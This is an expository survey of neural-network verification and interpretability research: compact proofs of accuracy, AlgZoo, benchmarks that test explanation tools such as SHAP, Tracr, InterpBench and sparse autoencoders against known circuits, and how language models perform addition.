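The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The properties to be proved for it were much more modest. They require the network to still recognize what one particular photograph shows after changes to its pixels, in some cases to a single pixel. A proof for one photograph doesn't apply to others. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole classes of encounters, which is feasible partly because those networks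 have only five inputs.

Transformers are harder to verify because attention involves more complicated functions than max(0, x). The competition's benchmark for image transformers used deliberately small networks, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The only language benchmark used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, after another model had converted each sentence into a list of 30 numbers.

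### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A general verifier works from a network's weights, without an explanation of the algorithm they carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using such an explanation to avoid most of the checking. The result, which they call a *compact proof*, guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs, whereas checking every input would give the exact accuracy.

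In one study, the reference system returns the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 small transformers on it, each with a single attention layer, and these were right on 99.92 percent of sequences on average. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the sequence 10, 3, 12, 7, the number 12 gets about 92 percent of the attention and 10 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 12.

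The first compact proof uses little of this explanation. It relies on attention producing a weighted average. Roughly, if the network answers 12 when the smaller numbers are all 10s and when they are all 3s, it will also answer 12 when they are a mixture of the two. The proof treats the last number in the sequence separately, because the network makes its prediction at that position. So the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

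Shorter proofs, which use the whole explanation, take about 2²¹ operations but guarantee an accuracy of only 70.2 percent. The guarantee is lower because a proof must use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. Suppose that a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number. If that number is small, the parts are 5 and 0, and if it is large, they are 1 and 4. The sum is always 5, but a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 1 + 0 = 1, even though the two minimums never occur together. Gross and colleagues found a way to recover much of this loss that takes little computation. They move the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

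Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of small errors the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. The attention calculation in these networks multiplies several tables of weights, each of which follows a simple pattern with some irregular remainder. The remainders have little effect on the actual product, but if the proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, the possible error becomes orders of magnitude larger and the guarantee becomes worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors fail to add up.

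### Two explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs can also help compare rival explanations. One dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging items, and performing two in a row gives another permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, which form the group S₅, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. As with modular addition, the full table of results is available, and many networks learn it perfectly.

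Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks use *representations*, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. This generalizes the clock method for modular addition, in which the matrices are rotations.

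Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found units whose inputs take only a few distinct values. Each value is shared by a set of permutations, such as all those that move the first item to the third place. These sets are called cosets, and they also appeared in the account of modular addition.

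A unit of this kind can help to decide whether the combined permutation moves an item from place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves the item in place 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves an item from some starting place to place 5. The combined permutation moves an item from place 1 to place 5 exactly when these two places are the same. The unit adds two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the intermediate place, and the second is the corresponding number for the starting place with its sign reversed. The sum is zero exactly when the places match, so activity in the unit is evidence against every answer that moves an item from place 1 to place 5. The activation function turns negative sums into zero, so a second unit with the signs reversed has to cover the cases the first misses. There are 25 combinations of original and final place, and together they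 identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions and said they had completely reverse engineered the networks. They found it worrying that two groups could study such a simple and well-understood task and disagree.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that each team had described part of one mechanism. For four items, the mechanism can be pictured using a tetrahedron. Every permutation of the tetrahedron's corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection, which can be written as a matrix. For five items, the figure has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. A unit's weights depend on where the matrices send particular corners. The weights therefore follow a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They are also the same for all permutations that send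 a corner to the same place, which explains the cosets.

Wu and colleagues also describe how the units work together. Let x and y be the two inputs and z a candidate answer. Each group of units contributes a score of the form

score = − Σ (b · Mb′) × max(0, a · (b − b′))

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners b and b′, a is a fixed direction, and M is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This matrix leaves every corner in place exactly when z is the right answer.

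If the corners have length 1, the product of a corner with itself is 1 and the product of two different corners is −1/4. Pairs in which b and b′ are the same corner add nothing to the score, because their second factor is zero. For the right answer, every other pair has a first factor of −1/4, so the minus sign makes its contribution small and positive. A wrong answer moves some corner b′ onto a different corner b, so the first factor for that pair is 1 and the minus sign makes its contribution negative. The right answer therefore scores highest, provided that a distinguishes the five corners.

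### Why a false explanation must not produce a false proof

To test these accounts, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier for each. Each verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy for the network. They required this minimum to be correct for any explanation. Without that requirement, a verifier could accept a bare claim that the network is 100 percent accurate and return that figure.

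The verifier meets the requirement by measuring how far the explanation is from the real network:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealized network.
2. It calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong answer in the idealized network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the two networks' scores can differ in a way that would reduce this lead.
4. It counts an input pair as proved if the lead is larger than the limit.

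For instance, if the right answer leads by 8 points in the idealized network and the real network can differ by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If the explanation is false, the idealized network will usually be far from the real one, so the limit on the difference will exceed the lead and the verifier will prove little or nothing.

The explanation saves time in the second step because the score in the formula above depends on the inputs and the candidate only through M. An idealized network made of such groups therefore has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs, and the verifier needs to run it only once.

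Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and all were perfectly accurate. The verifier based on Wu and colleagues' account proved that 45 of them were at least 95 percent accurate. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The verifier based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0 percent for every network. The representation account gave no useful bound either, because it does not specify how the hidden units multiply the matrices.

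Saving a second and a half has no practical value when the full check is this quick. The advantage should grow with larger groups, because the full check's running time grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the compact proof's grows with the square. Here the bound is mainly useful for measuring how much of the network an explanation covers.

### What a failed bound means

A bound of 0 percent is compatible with a perfectly accurate network, as these networks show, and with a true explanation. Stander and colleagues' observations about cosets hold for all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, but the observations leave many weights undetermined, and the verifier has to allow for the worst case for those weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they turned the coset account into a verifier. No formal rule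 determines how to translate a verbal explanation into a program, so a better translation might have given a higher bound.

In 45 of the 100 networks, they found departures from their account. Sometimes the direction a was not the same for all pairs of corners, and sometimes pairs were missing. The bound averaged 91.7 percent for the other 55 networks and 50.4 percent for all 100, which means that the verifier proved almost nothing about the 45 irregular ones. All 100 networks fitted the two earlier descriptions, so those descriptions alone would not have revealed these differences.

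Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and the results still supported it. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. They also conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor bound is weak evidence against it.

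### Networks too small to be this hard

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded the work on compact proofs by Gross and colleagues, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Most of its analysis concerns networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. ARC looks for an estimate of accuracy derived from the weights instead of from test results, but does not require a proof. It asks whether this estimate is at least as close to the true accuracy as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC therefore considers typical errors instead of worst-case errors, a change Gross and colleagues had suggested.

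The method works very well on a network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers. The network divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each wedge, it multiplies each number by a constant and compares the results. In four wedges, the constants guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the constants should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost the same, which by ARC's calculation happens about once in 13,000 cases. This is very close to the measured error rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of tests to find these failures.

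This approach is impractical for longer lists because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC considers this network more or less understood.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the units do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but it has 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's units could not be matched to units in the hand-built one. Most of the other 11 units in the trained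 network have many strong connections, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the units become more complicated. ARC would regard an estimate that matches random sampling for this network as a major breakthrough.

In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". They are far smaller than an ACAS Xu network, for which verifiers can prove useful properties. But a verifier can prove that a network never gives a certain answer in some region of its input space without anyone understanding the network's algorithm, whereas ARC wants to explain why the network is right as often as it is.

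Research has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for plain layered networks with random weights and many units in each layer. The method calculates how each layer changes the statistical distribution of its inputs, and estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does for the same number of arithmetic operations. In practice, some of the minor operations take most of the running time. The paper conjectures that a method of this type can match any estimation procedure, including for trained networks, if it is also given information about how training arrived at the weights.

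## Can known systems show whether explanation tools work?

A compact proof evaluates one explanation of one network. Researchers can also use known systems to test the tools that produce explanations. They apply a tool to a system that people already understand and check whether the tool finds how the system works.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience in this way on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other engineers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it exactly and record every transistor while it started up three video games. Any computer engineer can say what a good account of the chip looks like. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the numbers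 in small stores called registers or exchanges data with the rest of the machine. These are some of the results:

| Method | Finding | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only some | Transistors serve simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to brightness | The examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
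| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Registers affect the accumulator (true), but in one game the accumulator does not affect the registers (false) | The influence runs both ways |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

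The methods picked up real structure, but none led to the account in terms of instructions and registers. The choice of task partly explains this. Starting a game involves many functions at once, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. A brain also differs from a processor in many ways. But Jonas and Kording had unlimited, noise-free data, so a lack of data can't explain the result.

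### Scoring the inputs with SHAP and LIME

Tools for explaining neural networks can be tested in the same way. Two of the most common, LIME and SHAP, give each input feature a score for how much it raised or lowered a particular output. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the network on them, fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, and uses the weights as the scores. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's effect over the possible orders.

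Steging and colleagues applied both tools to their networks for the fictional welfare benefit. They already knew from dedicated test sets which conditions each network had failed to learn, so they could check whether the scores revealed the same faults. They averaged the size of the SHAP scores over 500 cases and listed the 20 features, out of 64, with the highest averages.

For the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, the list exposed the fault. Sex and type of patient were missing from it, and distance scored about as high as the irrelevant features. For the network trained on 50,000 type A cases, distance and type of patient both scored high, so someone who knew the law would have seen no reason to worry. Yet this network had not learned how the two features affect the outcome, and it was right on only 64 percent of the cases that test the distance condition.

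A low score doesn't always indicate a fault. Sex ranked fairly low in a network trained on 2,400 type B cases, but under the law it matters only for claimants between 60 and 65.

The distance condition is a form of exclusive or, since a short distance counts in favour of one type of patient and against the other. A small calculation shows why a ranking can't capture this. Suppose that a and b are each 1 half the time and that a network computes XOR. The expected output is 0.5 before either input is revealed. Revealing that a is 1 leaves it at 0.5, and then revealing that b is 0 raises it to 1, so b gets all the credit. In the opposite order, a gets it all. Each input therefore scores 0.25. The table gives the score of a in all four cases, next to its score in a network that computes "a and b":

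| a | b | Score of a under XOR | Score of a under "a and b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.375 |
| *Average size* | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The input b has the same averages, so the two networks get identical rankings although they compute different functions. The individual scores do differ, since a score for a = 1 is always positive under "a and b", while under XOR its sign depends on b. A researcher who already suspects that two features interact could look for this pattern, but averaging the sizes of the scores removes it.

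### Writing a program into a network's weights

SHAP and LIME only score inputs. Other tools search for circuits, and testing them requires a network whose correct circuit is already known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces such networks with a compiler that translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer, without any training.

The programs are in a language called RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that changes the value at each position separately becomes a layer of ordinary hidden units. An operation that collects values from other positions becomes an attention layer. One short program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x:

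1. Set "is_x" to 1 where the symbol is x and to 0 elsewhere.
2. Set the output to the average of "is_x" over all positions up to and including this one.

For the text "xacx", the first step gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr works out which values each step can produce, turns each step into a block of weights, and assigns the blocks to layers. It also reserves separate activations for the result of every step. The finished network passes 14 numbers per position from layer to layer. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds "is_x" and one holds the output. The program needs only two layers, but the network has four because attention layers and layers of hidden units must alternate. The first attention layer and the last layer of hidden units do nothing. The first layer of hidden units computes "is_x", and the second attention layer averages it over the positions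 so far. Anyone can therefore tell from the program that a tool is wrong if it includes the first attention layer in the circuit.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that these networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share activations. A tool could do well on such a network and fail on an ordinary one, or the reverse. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. This removed unneeded features and made less important ones overlap, as seems to happen in trained networks. But Gupta and colleagues point out that any component that was entirely zero before compression stays zero afterward.

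### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

Their own solution is to train a network in the ordinary way while forcing it to use a particular circuit. They build on *interchange intervention training*, an earlier method that turns the test for causal abstraction into a loss function. The designer assigns each variable of an algorithm to a part of the network, such as an attention head. During training, a program makes the same swaps between runs as the test does, in both the algorithm and the network, and penalizes the network if their outputs differ.

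This method never intervenes on parts of the network that the designer has not assigned to a variable, so it can miss their effect on the output. Suppose the algorithm calculates 3x and then adds 2, and the network has three hidden units, with only the first assigned to 3x. The network could store 3x in the first unit, x in the second and −x in the third, and output their sum plus 2. Its output would always be correct, because the last two units cancel out, and it would pass every test that swaps the first unit's value. But when x is 1, swapping in the second unit's value from a run with x = 5 changes the output from 5 to 9, so the second unit affects the output although it is not supposed to be in the circuit.

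Gupta and colleagues introduce *strict interchange intervention training*, which swaps the values of network parts not assigned to the known circuit and penalizes the network if its output becomes incorrect. They used it to train 86 small transformers, 85 on circuits from compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit researchers had found in GPT-2 for completing a sentence with the right name.

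Gupta and colleagues analysed 16 of the program-based networks in detail. The unassigned parts had little effect on the output, whereas many of them affected it in networks trained without the strict penalty. The weights were also distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. But the output did change when the researchers set unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping their values. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

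They then ran five circuit-finding methods on these 16 networks and checked how well each separated the true circuit's connections from the others. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, did best in most cases. EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients (measures of how the output responds to tiny changes), did poorly. A refined version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages several such estimates and was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network it can remove. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits identified by people, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

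The poor results for EAP and subnetwork probing may be due as much to the benchmark as to the methods. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every intervention test. Both methods depend on gradients, so planting the circuit this way may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Does a faithful circuit match the known one?

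Researchers don't know the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so they measure a proposed circuit's *faithfulness*. They keep the circuit, replace the signals from everything outside it, and check how much of the network's behaviour remains. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tools that look inside language models, includes a name-completion task. For this task, it compares proposed circuits with a known one in a network trained using InterpBench's method, and measures faithfulness in several ordinary models.

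The first column of scores below gives the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. Higher is better, and guessing would score about 0.5. The other two columns give the average gap in faithfulness between circuits of various sizes and the full model, and 0 is best.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
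| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP, replacing signals with their average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, replacing signals with those from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Measuring each connection's effect exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Comparing signals without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| *Random scores* | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

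The two measures often disagree, though EAP-IG does well on both. Exact measurement gives the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 but does worse than random on the known circuit. EAP with average signals is second best of these methods on the known circuit, but in GPT-2 it is much less faithful than EAP with signals from another input. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact measurement did poorly because it is slow, so they could only run it on fewer examples. The first column also comes from one small network, and the 0.44 for random scores shows that chance can shift these results by several points. The table is therefore weak evidence against any single method, but it does not support treating faithfulness as a substitute for finding the true circuit.

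In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with higher faithfulness scores also reproduce more of the full network's answers on new inputs. They altered known circuits by swapping some connections for others, keeping the size the same, and compared the circuits in pairs. In ten InterpBench networks, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs when the replacement signals came from other inputs. When the replacements were zeros, the figure reached 70 percent in two of the networks. In one network, the worse circuit scored higher in 72 percent of comparisons with the known circuit, and the higher-scoring circuits reproduced 61 percentage points fewer answers on average.

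They attribute this to what they call *context distortion*. Replacing the signals outside a circuit gives the remaining parts inputs they would not receive in normal operation, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work well on those inputs. In 96 of 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had scored higher, restoring some of the original signals made the better circuit score higher. The problem also affects circuits that discovery methods find in language models, where the worse circuit scored higher in 13 to 24 percent of pairs across four tasks.

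These percentages don't measure how often faithfulness picks the wrong mechanism, because Geng and colleagues judge which circuit is better by its answers. They get those answers while also replacing signals from outside the circuit, so their standard is another behavioural test with the same kind of distortion. However, the known circuits reproduced at least 97 percent of the answers on this test.

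### Hiding known features in artificial activations

Circuit-finding tools are used to identify which parts of a network matter, while *sparse autoencoders* are used to split its activations into meaningful features. Many researchers believe that a network can store more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction, with some overlap between directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and is trained to rebuild each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that the learned directions match the features the original network uses.

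Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of directions and the correct number of active features, which made the original directions easier to recover.

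When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features; one matched three out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, matched 99.9 percent. It always uses a fixed number of directions for each example, which may have limited its ability to reconstruct the activations in other ways. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, all four types accounted for 71 percent of the variation. TopK then found 43 percent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features.

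Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only if a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They measured how well each learned direction detects the feature it matches best, using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best autoencoders scored about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained on labels of which features were present scored 0.974, so the activations contained enough information for better detection. The type of autoencoder that rebuilt the activations most accurately was among those that detected features poorly.

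The best design differs between the two tests. An autoencoder called Matryoshka, which learns general features before specific ones, had the best detection scores in the larger test but was among the three that found fewer than a tenth of the features in the smaller one. These scores measure different things, since an autoencoder can accurately detect the features it has found and still miss most of the others. The data also differ. Two random directions overlap nearly three times as much in 100 dimensions as in 768, and only the larger test has the structure of general and specific features that Matryoshka was designed for. A ranking of tools on artificial data may therefore depend heavily on how the researcher thinks real features are organized. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and warn that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

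They nevertheless argue that an autoencoder that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. A theoretical study, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), also found that sparse autoencoders generally fail to fully recover features unless the features are extremely sparse.

Known features can expose faulty measures as well as faulty tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six scores that researchers use to compare autoencoders for language models, and was able to test three of them on artificial activations with known features. One of the three measures how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association from a classifier. At some settings, this score fell as the autoencoders' true quality rose. It also fell as autoencoders were trained on a real language model, and so did a second score. If the two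 scores were right, training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both. The most reliable score uses 113 datasets, while the two faulty ones use two each.

Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on real language models, whose features they didn't know. They trained autoencoders with some of their main components fixed at or near random values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), so high scores on these measures don't show that an autoencoder has learned the model's features.

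### Marked wrong for being right

All these tests require someone to decide what the right explanation is. For a microprocessor or a compiled transformer, the design determines this. For a network that was free to learn its own way of doing a task, the reference system describes the task, but the network may do something else, and a tool that correctly reported this would get a lower score.

The welfare benefit shows how easily this could happen. The network trained on 2,400 type A cases did no better than chance on the distance set, so SHAP described it well by ranking distance with the noise. Judged by the law, that ranking was wrong. Steging and colleagues could tell that it fitted the network because they had used dedicated tests to measure the network's behaviour separately from the law.

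It is harder to tell whether a tool works when its claim concerns an internal step. Part of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests whether tools can find a chosen variable inside a language model. For two-digit addition, the variable is the 1 carried to the tens column. If a model is adding 17 + 25 and a tool replaces its carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best tool produced the expected answer in 65 percent of tests on Llama 3.1, and none did better than chance on Gemma 2. On simple multiple-choice questions, where the variables were the answer and its position in the list, the same tool scored between 91 and 100 percent.

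Mueller and colleagues suggest that the tools may have failed to find the carry, that the models may add without one, or that the models may store it in a form these tools can't read. If the models add without a carry, a low score is the correct result, and any tool that seems to find one gets a higher score on the leaderboard by mistake.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on this benchmark, nonlinear methods were substantially better at finding variables. They may have found variables that simpler tools missed. But some of the improvement could come from the mapping itself, because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear mapping can make almost any algorithm appear to fit a network, even an untrained one. Testing on new examples, as the benchmark does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

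A hand-built network for the same task doesn't settle whether an explanation tool works, either. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) designed small networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane, and trained others with the same layout. Bleher's tool maps which groups of units influence one another. Its maps had at most 23 elements for the hand-built networks and up to 365 for the trained ones. Untrained networks with random weights gave maps about as large as the trained ones did, so the larger maps don't show that training produces a more tangled mechanism. In one layout, five of the 12 maps from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's map for the same quadrant.

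Compiled networks and those with a planted circuit avoid the problem because their designers choose the mechanism, but they are less realistic. Each InterpBench network is tiny and performs a single task, while a language model performs many with the same weights. The planted circuit also specifies only what whole components such as attention heads do, so it can't be used to grade a claim about how a head works internally.

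A tool's failure to find a planted circuit counts against it only if the planting didn't cause the failure. Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find the circuit in their simple networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models, but their own results suggest that EAP is an exception. It did poorly on their networks, where gradients were unusually small, yet it found highly faithful circuits in several ordinary language models in Mueller and colleagues' tests.

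Most of these benchmarks also check only where a circuit is, and a tool can locate every component correctly without explaining what any of them does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench to test explanations written by AI agents. The original program gives the correct explanation of each component, but circuits in naturally trained models have no such program. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective right answer. Planting a known behaviour in a full-sized language model makes the test more realistic, but it determines only what the model does, not how.

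## What carries over to networks for which no full reference exists?

Nobody can write down the right output for every input to the networks that matter most, which answer questions, write programs and advise people. People can also rarely specify the relations in language or vision precisely enough to propose an algorithm a network might be using, as Darade and Thorat (2026) point out in *Represented Is Not Computed*. An auditor of a general model therefore lacks the standard of comparison that the experiments on tort law, Othello and clock arithmetic relied on.

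Researchers have partial substitutes for a full reference. They can study a general model on tasks that have exact answers, such as addition. They can train a known behaviour into a model and see whether auditors find it. They can also check a model against requirements that cover only part of what it should do.

### How language models add

For addition, the reference system supplies every answer and a familiar procedure, with columns and carries. A language model trained on text of all kinds may use a different procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama3-8B, solve short problems such as 226 − 68. They ranked the hidden units by how much the answer changed when they replaced a unit's activation with its value from another problem. About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer's units,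 were enough to produce correct answers.

Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. Only a combination of patterns can determine the answer. For example, only three numbers between 150 and 180 end in 8, and a unit for a narrower range could pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*.

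Their program matched 91 percent of the important units to a pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong matched more of these units than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. On the problems it got wrong, the units gave the correct answer slightly less support. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the patterns to look for, so the model's own categories may be different.

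In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel calculations. One estimates that the sum is near 92. In the other, which uses only the last digits, the model has in effect memorized that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a list of references, it helped predict the year of volume 36 of a journal that had started in 1960, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

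### Clocks in a larger model

Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that language models similarly place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and use the clock method to combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b. The main evidence is that a helix for the sum fits the activations very well. But other ways of combining the two numbers could produce the same helix, so the fit is weaker evidence for the clock method than for the helical representation.

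*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions suited to modular arithmetic, such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It doesn't add modulo 12 directly, even though it represents the months as a circle.

Interventions in both directions support this. When the researchers copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the question about August into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, and such transfers never made it answer with a month. The same 28 hidden units in one layer do the addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

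These units use waves, as the small networks do, but the main periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. This may explain why the transfers sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100, so waves with these periods have the same values at 14 and 114.

The wave account and the bag-of-heuristics account are more compatible than they sound. A unit that responds when a sum ends in 4 can be described as a heuristic or as part of a wave with period 10. As with the clock and the pizza, some of the disagreement is about how detailed the description should be.

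*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a shared circuit like this gives grounds for trusting the model on untested sums, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. The month questions show why that condition matters. With intervals of up to a year, Llama answered 82 percent of them correctly, and most mistakes occurred when the count ran past December. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, transferring its activations into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June.

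A change of wording can also make a model fail at a sum it can otherwise do. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and stories. Many of the same units were important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these units' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The researchers conclude that the formats share a circuit and differ only in how well they activate it. However, the copied activations come from late layers, where the successful run has already worked out the answer. The result may mainly show that the model outputs its answers through the same units in every format.

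### Carries that can be read but not changed

Long sums are harder because a model that writes from left to right needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers at a time. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the quantity passed to the hundreds is

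14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is 1. An error of 0.1 in the estimate does no harm in this case. If the true value were 0.95, the same error could turn a carry of 0 into 1 and make the digit one too high. The model's mistakes did cluster where the quantity was close to a whole number. Probes could often read the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one.

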